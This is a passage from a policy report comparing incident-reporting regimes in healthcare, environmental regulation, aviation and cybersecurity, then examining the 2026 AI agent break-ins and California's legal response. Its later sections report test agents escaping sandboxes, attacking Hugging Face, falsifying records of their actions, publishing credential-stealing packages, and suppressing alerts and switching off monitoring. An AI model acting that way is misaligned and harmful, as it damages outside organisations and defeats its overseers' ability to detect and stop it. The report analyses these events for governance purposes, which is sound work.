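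A second 2012 study by HHS OIG looked at the systems through which hospitals report harm to their state, which captured even fewer events. According to HealthExec, only about 12% of harmful events met the states' criteria for reporting, and hospitals reported only 1%. Hospitals' internal systems had missed most of the rest too, so hospitals were mostly not hiding them. A legal duty to report is of little use if the organisation hasn't recognised the event.

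HHS OIG's July 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals had missed half of these events, often because they defined harm narrowly. The new study also counted events that hospitals had found by means other than reports, so its result cannot be compared directly with the much lower capture rate from 2012. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of the 94 events hospitals did capture, reviews of medical records flagged the most, at 54%, followed by real-time monitoring of patients, at 40%. Hospitals might have missed many of these events if they had only waited for reports.

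Advisory Board (2025) reports that hospitals investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events for which there was enough information, and that 11 of these investigations led to improvements such as staff training or closer monitoring. Hospitals often skipped an investigation because they thought the harm was a known risk of the treatment, or believed they had already found and fixed the cause. Those can be good reasons in a single case, but if ten patients suffer the same known complication in a month, only an investigation will show whether something has changed.

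HHS OIG also asked the federal agency that runs Medicare to make inspectors pay more attention to how hospitals deal with harm. The recommendation was closed in November 2025 without being implemented.

### Collecting reports in place of learning

Carl Macrae, a safety researcher, argued in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) that healthcare had copied the most visible part of aviation's approach, collecting reports, but neglected the investigation that made them useful. Managers encouraged staff to report as much as possible and treated a rising total as a sign of a good safety culture. England's national system was receiving more than a million reports a year, far more than anyone could investigate properly.

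In Macrae's account, airlines have small groups of specialists who look for surprising or worrying reports, investigate their causes, and check that someone deals with the problem. He wanted hospitals to collect less and investigate more. On this view, a hospital manager should ask what the hospital did about last month's reports rather than why the number fell this month.

Macrae argues from experience of both industries and did not compare hospitals that collected fewer reports with hospitals that collected more. The American figures support him only in part. They confirm that hospitals did little with many of the reports they had, but in 2012 American hospitals missed far more cases because nobody reported them. An AI regulator could have either problem. A narrow definition like California's might leave it with almost nothing to investigate, while a duty to report every odd behaviour would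 leave it collecting many reports and doing little with them, as Macrae describes.

### Pollution that fell on paper

Environmental reporting works by making information public rather than through confidential learning. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. American factories that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must estimate how much of it they release each year, and the EPA publishes each factory's figures.

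*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the EPA first published the data, in 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most then reduced their emissions more than others in their industry. This suggests that publication influenced managers' decisions, although regulators and campaigners were probably pressing the same companies.

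Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and the late 1990s. This figure, which supporters of disclosure often cite, overstates what the inventory achieved. Some of the reductions would have happened without it, because Congress tightened the law on air pollution in 1990 and the EPA ran a separate campaign to get companies to cut toxic emissions voluntarily.

The reporting threshold also made the drop look bigger. Suppose a factory processes 26,000 pounds of a chemical one year and releases 5,000, then processes 24,000 pounds the next year and releases about 4,600. It is now below the 25,000-pound threshold and no longer has to report, so the published total falls by 5,000 pounds even though pollution fell by only about 400. In a 2008 study, Lori Bennear estimated that thresholds could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. A computing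 threshold for AI could have the same effect.

The companies also produced the figures themselves, often by calculation rather than measurement. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared these figures with readings from the EPA's air monitors. The large cuts that companies reported did not always coincide with similar drops in the monitor readings.

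They also checked the numbers for signs that they were made up. In many sets of natural measurements, about 30% of the figures begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9, which is known as Benford's law. Reported releases of lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not follow this pattern. That gives a regulator a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove fraud, since engineers who round their estimates can also disturb the pattern. The monitors are an imperfect check too, because they pick up pollution from traffic and from businesses that don't report.

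### Water suppliers that had to write to customers

A later rule allowed a cleaner comparison. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to tell their customers each year which contaminants they found and which drinking-water rules they broke. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people must mail the report to every customer, while smaller ones can use less direct methods.

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 Massachusetts drinking water suppliers from 1990 to 2003 and compared how violations changed at larger and smaller suppliers. They estimated that having to mail water quality reports to customers cut total violations by 30 to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57%.

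Customers could not switch to another water company, so ordinary competition can't explain the result. Managers may have wanted to avoid complaints or the embarrassment of admitting a violation to everyone in town. Large suppliers have more money and staff than small ones and might have improved faster anyway, which weakens the comparison. Still, unlike the evidence on aviation, the study has a comparison group and follows many suppliers over many years.

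The number of violations also depends on how often suppliers test. A large supplier violated the federal rule on bacteria if more than 5% of its monthly samples tested positive. If three of 40 samples are positive, the share is 7.5% and the supplier is in violation. If it takes another 21 samples and all are clean, the share drops to 4.9% and it is no longer in violation, though the water is the same. In *Sampling Out* (2009), Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead found evidence that some Massachusetts suppliers did take extra samples strategically. An AI developer could similarly run a safety test repeatedly and report the average of all the runs, or only the best.

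### A famous success that did not hold up

This report earlier described the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows as a near-ideal example of disclosure. In their 2003 study, Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and found that grading reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Later writers widely cited this result as proof that a simple grade could protect people's health.

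*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with more hospital data and a second set of records on illnesses that doctors must report, and did not confirm the effect. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began, so illness in Los Angeles was unusually high beforehand and would have fallen anyway. The same apparent benefit appeared in other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading.

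The re-analysis was about illness, so grades may still have influenced where people ate and how restaurants prepared for inspections. But the re-analysis weakens the case for one of the three policies that Fung and colleagues rated highly effective. Governments often introduce reporting rules after a bad year, and the next year would probably have been better even without them. If AI incidents fall after a new law, officials will have to rule out the possibility that they would have fallen anyway.

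### Why copies of the aviation system disappointed

A voluntary system depends heavily on companies' willingness to join, as the railways show. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential system for reporting near misses, which was modelled on ASRS and also run by NASA. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and that some of those left because they did not find it effective. Companies vary greatly in size, so those 23 could employ more than 3% of the workforce. Even so, the results were very different from those of ASRS, despite the same operator and a similar design.

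Wei and Heim attribute ASRS's success partly to its confidentiality, NASA's neutrality and the industry's early involvement in its design. They doubt AI companies would cooperate as readily, because these companies compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. A regulator that worked as closely with AI companies as the FAA does with airlines might also start to serve the companies' interests.

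Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems aim for both learning and accountability, and they suggest building separate ones. The two aims are hard to combine because a learning system has to make people feel safe enough to admit mistakes, while an accountability system has to make companies fear the consequences of bad conduct. Aviation has a system of each kind. Airlines must report accidents to the authorities, while individual pilots report near misses in confidence to NASA.

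Compulsory reporting has had some measurable success in cybersecurity. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, who found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having to report. But complaints are an imperfect measure, because many victims never complain and others don't know where the thief got their data.

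The same study shows how much the definition of a reportable breach can matter. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, which a thief can't read without the key. Companies then did not report breaches in which the thief had also stolen the key. When states closed this gap, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. California's injury condition for reporting stolen model weights leaves a similar gap.

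Vague reporting duties also make evasion easier. When American rules did not specify which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers gave confusing answers and denied that the faults concerned safety. One of them later recalled cars for those same faults.

Wei and Heim compare how systems are designed but do not measure which design prevents the most harm. They also do not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, and they acknowledge that another policy might achieve the same goals better.

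### What carries over to AI

The more successful schemes reached people who could remove the hazard themselves. United's warning went to pilots who would soon fly the same approach, and the water reports put pressure on the managers who ran the treatment works. NASA also had specialists whose job was to read the reports, while many hospitals investigated only a minority of theirs. Results were easier to trust when someone outside the company could check them against the air monitors or medical records.

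An AI regulator could copy these features. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and found that comparisons can help even when the two fields differ greatly. Learning that a policy that worked elsewhere would fail for AI is useful in itself. Four differences matter most for reporting.

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but there are too few AI firms for any of them to stay anonymous. ASRS also protects individuals who might lose their licences, whereas the state AI laws mainly require reports from companies. A system closer to ASRS would let an engineer at a frontier developer report a near miss in confidence to a neutral body, without going through the company's lawyers.

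Having few firms also makes success hard to measure. Suppose ten developers average one serious incident each per year, and a new law reduces this by 30%, about the smallest effect that Bennear and Olmstead found. The expected total falls from ten to seven. But a total that averages ten commonly varies by about three from year to year by chance, so nobody could tell after one year whether the law had worked. Bennear and Olmstead, by contrast, had data on 517 suppliers over 14 years.

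On the other hand, a regulator can get to know ten companies well and put them all under the same legal duty, without having to persuade 800 railways to join.

United's warning about the approach to Dulles was still useful six weeks later, in December 1974, because the approach was just as dangerous. An AI developer, however, may replace a model within months, and a warning about the old model's behaviour may not apply to the new one. Slow investigations are therefore a bigger problem in AI than in aviation, where companies fly the same type of aircraft for decades. Reports will stay useful longer if they describe a cause that several models share, such as a method of getting past safeguards or a training reward that encourages cheating.

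It is clear when an aircraft has hit a mountain, but hospital staff and outside reviewers disagreed about what counted as harm. AI is closer to the hospital case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* shows that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts violations of intellectual property rights as harm but leaves out near misses, while the AI Incident Database accepts near-harms.

Scores on tests of what models can do also become distorted once companies start to aim for them, as Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. In their computer simulation of the AI market, keeping the test questions secret made scores on most tests a better guide to users' satisfaction, but a worse guide on a few. A simulation can't show what real companies would do, but this one suggests that secrecy alone won't give regulators a measure as dependable as a laboratory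 test for bacteria.

Aviation learned a lot from near misses because they are common and similar to the accidents they warn of. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, and an estimate that near misses may be up to 300 times as frequent as harmful events. When a plane clears a mountain by a hundred feet, everyone understands the crash it nearly had. Near misses can be harder to identify for rare, extreme AI harms. If an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and does no damage, experts can disagree about whether it came close to causing a catastrophe or did something annoying but harmless.

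Deaths from AI-made pathogens can't measure success the way water violations did, because there may be no such deaths for years whether the reporting system is good or bad. Officials could instead use the hospital inspectors' method. They would find failures without relying on the developer's reports, for instance by having an auditor read a sample of its logs, and count how many the developer had noticed, reported, investigated and fixed. This would show at which step warnings were being lost, though not how many catastrophes reporting had prevented.

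## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 as a test of reporting

In the summer of 2026, frontier developers disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents make it possible to trace real warnings from detection to response and to examine whether they changed recipients' decisions.

### Who told whom, and how late

The best-documented break-in began during an OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. They got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July.

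Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

A legal deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident does not yet apply during the days when only the victim knows about it. California's portal also accepts reports from the public, so a victim could alert the state first. But the victim would have to work out that a frontier developer's agents were behind the attack, which is hard.

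Several other disclosures followed.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed | What they disclosed | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its systems | Public |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its agents had carried out that intrusion | Public; OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations | Public |
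| August | Meta | Its agents under test had entered outside systems | Public |
| 10 September | OpenAI | Its agents had gained access in June to a system of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | Australian government |
| September | Google | Its agents under test had entered outside systems; Google disclosed this after a press report | Public |
| Late September | OpenAI | Its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau | Public |

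Most of Anthropic's delay, about three months for the earliest incident, passed before anyone at the company knew there was something to report. Anthropic publicly disclosed the incidents a week after it started looking for them.

The Australian government heard about the June access at least ten weeks after it happened. The remedy is better monitoring if OpenAI discovered the access only in September, or a reporting deadline if it discovered the access in July and waited. To tell which, a regulator needs the dates of both the incident and its discovery, but California's form does not have fields for both.

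In May, about two months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that this came to light only later. If OpenAI had recognised and reported it at the time, other developers would have had those two months to check whether their own agents could escape.

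California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of earlier escapes, in the words of CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Reporting to an outsider can help when a company ignores such signs, because the outsider may press the company to act, but not when nobody notices them.

### Which reports the law required

In the state's view, California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

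LawAI agrees that three of SB 53's four kinds of incident did not apply, because they require injury or catastrophic harm. It considers the fourth, deception of the developer, less clear. Some agents falsified records of their actions, which looks like deception. The test was meant to measure hacking rather than dishonesty, so the law's exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply.

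But OpenAI would also have had to conclude that this behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to LawAI, public information does not confirm whether the internal model mainly responsible for the attack was above SB 53's computing threshold. A company lawyer could reasonably cite either point as grounds for not reporting.

No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, as the governor's office noted in an announcement published by Random Length News as *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). It is harder to tell whether any developer reported one of the other break-ins to California, because such reports are confidential and the state's anonymised summaries start only in January 2027.

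OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office about Hugging Face, but LawAI thinks the duty to report was uncertain in the EU too, so the disclosure doesn't show that EU law works better. The AI Act counts serious harm to property as a serious incident, but "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice also count serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither text is binding, and at first glance both cover only attacks on a model. LawAI argues that they also cover attacks by a model, because their examples include a model that copies its own weights out of the company.

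The Act may also not cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model that led the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, during the incident. The Act covers indirect involvement, so LawAI considers Sol's part in the attack the more natural reason for the report. Once the duty to report applied, OpenAI would have had to describe the internal model's role as well. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report the incident to the AI Office.

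OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported the Australian one. LawAI suspects that the unclear definition is part of the reason. The Act lets European regulators share information with their American counterparts, so US officials could in principle learn about a Californian company's incident from European regulators.

Most of what the public knows about the attack therefore comes from the victim's disclosure and the developer's voluntary explanation. A developer that wanted to stay silent would have had a good legal argument for doing so in California and a fair one in Europe.

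### What developers did differently

In an account published on 26 August, OpenAI listed many changes it had made since July, including more isolated sandboxes, restricted internet access, tighter controls over model weights and more monitoring. *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, from the technology outlet Diario TI, adds that the company paused part of its work on frontier models and slowed some training while it assessed whether the new safeguards worked. OpenAI also widened a review of its models' past activity. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, the contacts with American government websites came to light after such a review.

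One of the pauses had at least one cause besides the break-in. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI held back some internal work on its Astra model after finding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI would have made that finding even if the break-in had not happened.

These changes are weak evidence for the value of reporting. A company that finds its agents attacking a third party has strong reasons to fix the problem whether or not it tells anyone. Reporting helped OpenAI only if Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July led it to check its own tests. The dates fit that explanation, but also fit OpenAI finding the problem by itself.

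The new safeguards did not prevent another escape. California's complaint against OpenAI, as IBTimes UK describes it, alleges that on 20 September an agent left its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. If that is right, OpenAI had become much quicker at detecting an escape but still had no automatic way to stop one. An incident report that gave only the time of detection would show the improvement but not the two-hour delay in stopping the run.

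Anthropic's search of its test records, which began two days after OpenAI's announcement, is much better evidence that one company's report can change another's decisions. Without that announcement, Anthropic might have found its own break-ins later or not at all.

OpenAI's report led Anthropic to check whether its own models had broken into other organisations. Once Anthropic knew that they had, it had reason enough to change its tests, whatever had happened at OpenAI. Any later fixes therefore cannot be credited to OpenAI's report alone.

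The order of events is the only evidence of what led Meta and Google to find and disclose their incidents. Both disclosed after OpenAI, so OpenAI's announcement may have prompted them to search their records, but their own monitoring could also have found the incidents. Google went public after a press report, which suggests that journalists had at least some influence on when it disclosed, though not necessarily on when it began looking for incidents.

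Companies could remove this doubt by stating in each incident disclosure when they started looking and why. This would take one line on a reporting form. After a few years, a regulator could count how often one developer's warning led another to find a problem. Kolt and colleagues predicted this effect on industry practice, but nobody has measured it.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, described misbehaving models as a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News. He was complaining that California had singled out his company, but if he is right, that also supports a rule covering every major lab. Officials would still have to check whether the break-ins share a cause, since one company may have built a weak sandbox while another misconfigured a good one.

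### From the disclosure to new rules in California

California is the clearest case of policymakers acting on what developers disclosed. Twenty days after OpenAI's announcement, state officials told legislators that SB 53 did not cover the attack. On 22 August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models that get around a company's internal controls. These internal measures would make incidents easier to find, but a company could comply with both without reporting any to the state.

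Journalists disagree about how big a reversal this was. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed. Diario TI more cautiously points out that in its August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI asked for state rules that matched federal and international ones and warned about the cost of fragmented regulation, but did not mention SB 53 by name. OpenAI also had something to gain from its request, since it was under heavy criticism and a monitoring duty would bind its competitors too.

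On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order giving state agencies two months to recommend changes to the law. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he wanted proposals for outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of their safety frameworks, and an emergency shutdown. He also wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The governor's announcement named the Hugging Face attack as an example of what the new definition should cover.

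This is close to what supporters of reporting hope for. Officials found that the existing definition did not cover a documented event and set out to revise it to include such an event.

LawAI responded to the order with proposed amendments, which show how such a definition might work. Developers would have to report four kinds of event as soon as they occur, whether or not anyone is harmed:

- somebody gains access to unreleased model weights, alters them or copies them without permission;
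- a model gets around its developer's controls;
- a model carries out a cyberattack by itself;
- critical infrastructure suffers damage or disruption.

A developer can observe each of these without first estimating how much the risk of catastrophe has risen. The attack on Hugging Face would count as both an evasion of controls and a cyberattack, and the RubyGems incident probably would too. The September escape to an outside chatbot would count as an evasion of controls. An agent's "unexpected" visit to a government website may or may not qualify, depending on what the agent did there and whether it was supposed to be online.

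LawAI would also apply the duty to developers rather than to models above a computing threshold, so that nobody would have to work out how much computing power had gone into an internal prototype. Developers would have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, and report near misses and anything else they considered important to public safety. Cal OES could add new categories by regulation, demand records and testimony, and send confidential alerts to other developers exposed to the same weakness.

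The last of these powers was missing from the 2026 response. Anthropic learned about OpenAI's incident from a public announcement. If OpenAI had reported the incident to Cal OES without announcing it publicly, the office would have had no clear authority under SB 53 to warn Anthropic.

A broader definition would produce more reports. OpenAI has told investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Suppose five developers each reported 80 incidents a year and each incident took one investigator two weeks. The state would receive about eight reports a week. A small team could read them all, but investigating them all would take about 17 full-time investigators, so the state would have to choose which ones to investigate.

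Newsom published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation at Johns Hopkins University. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report recommends that developers report more kinds of incident, and critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours.

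The wider definition would probably make more difference than the shorter deadline. Under the present definition, the state did not think a report on the attack on Hugging Face was due, so the deadline was irrelevant. For an incident that goes unnoticed for about 90 days, as Anthropic's earliest one did, cutting the deadline from 15 days to two would reduce the total delay by about 12%, from 105 days to 92. The shorter deadline matters most when a developer finds a problem while it is still going on, because an escaped agent can do a great deal in 15 days.

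The November report also recommends making independent testing compulsory. The two auditing laws that Newsom signed in September don't require any company to use an auditor. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they will keep getting work. The report also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

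Other factors besides the disclosures contributed to these responses. Newsom issued his order shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and after the heads of several AI companies backed a slowdown. He is also a likely candidate for president in 2028 and has contrasted California's plans with the lack of federal rules.

Officials could have found the gap in SB 53 before the incident by reading the law's definitions. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, considers Newsom's choice of the narrower law a mistake. Because of the incident, the governor had to explain the drafting problem to voters. Reports may often influence legislation this way, but only if they are public, and SB 53 sends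 incident reports to an office that keeps them confidential.

The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Wiener, who has won a seat in Congress, has pledged to propose AI safety legislation there. Until California passes a new law, the injury conditions and the 15-day deadline remain in force.

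### The lawsuit over OpenAI's incidents

Two days before Newsom published the recommendations, Bonta sued OpenAI. In his 31-page complaint (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026), he accuses the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about it. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The claims are public nuisance and unfair competition, neither of which is specific to AI.

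The complaint's most important allegation for reporting is that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public by the time of the lawsuit but had told investigators of more than 80. If those figures are right, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents that OpenAI knew about. Bonta also argues that the extent of the risk is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency".

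No court has tested these claims. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the 80 cases were reported by OpenAI and are not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been brief escapes that didn't affect anyone else's systems. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to publish others, for instance if an affected organisation had not yet fixed a weakness.

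Pusateri complained that the suit singles OpenAI out. He also told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July to understand what its models were doing. He pointed to its technical reports, the independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

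Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI may have published more about its failures than the law required and still have left out most of them. A reader who saw 27 disclosures might reasonably have taken them for a full list, and would then have underestimated how often the company lost control of its agents.

OpenAI gave the higher figure to Bonta's office, which can demand documents and had issued a subpoena around the end of September as part of a broader inquiry. OpenAI says it cooperated, so it might have disclosed the figure without the subpoena. But the episode supports LawAI's argument that whoever receives incident reports should also be able to investigate, a power SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES.

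### Whether the suit will make companies quieter

The lawsuit gives other developers a reason to disclose less. Attorney General Bonta's figure of "80 known incidents" came from OpenAI's own account of how often it lost control. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta used both disclosures against the company, according to the Associated Press.

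A lawyer at a competing company could conclude that publishing safety research is riskier than withholding it. LawAI has also argued that prosecutors could try to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to break-ins by AI agents, although courts would first have to settle difficult questions about intent. A candid incident report might then become evidence in a criminal case.

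But staying silent has also become riskier. Part of Bonta's case is that OpenAI told the public its testing was under strict control when it was not. A developer that discloses its failures as they happen is less exposed to that charge. British Columbia is also suing OpenAI, claiming that it failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a user who later carried out a mass school shooting. That case concerns a dangerous user rather than a dangerous model, but it also makes withholding a warning legally riskier.

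Which effect is stronger will depend partly on why a court rules against OpenAI, if it does. If the company loses mainly because its own reports prove that its tests were unsafe, other companies will learn to write less down. If it loses because its public assurances were false, others can avoid the same outcome either by disclosing more incidents or by no longer making assurances. The second option is easier, and would leave the public with less information than before.

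The fines in California's suit will probably matter less than the other remedies it seeks. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the fines would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of that size. A court could also count violations in ways that produce a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to its practices, either of which could cost far more.

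Legislators could reduce the conflict when they rewrite SB 53. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could go further by treating companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focusing on monitoring rather than penalising them. If California adopted a safe harbour that protected the report but not the conduct, an attorney general could still sue over an attack like the one on Hugging Face, since the victim's own records document much of it.

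So far, legal pressure has not visibly silenced OpenAI. Both publications that Bonta cites appeared after his subpoena, when the company knew he was collecting evidence. But a subpoena is milder than a lawsuit, and OpenAI was already under so much scrutiny that further silence might have hurt it more than another admission. Its competitors are in a different position because nobody has yet sued them over their break-ins. If their incident disclosures become rarer or vaguer after 16 November while auditors and victims keep finding escapes, the lawsuit will have discouraged reporting, a harm that no court will take into account.
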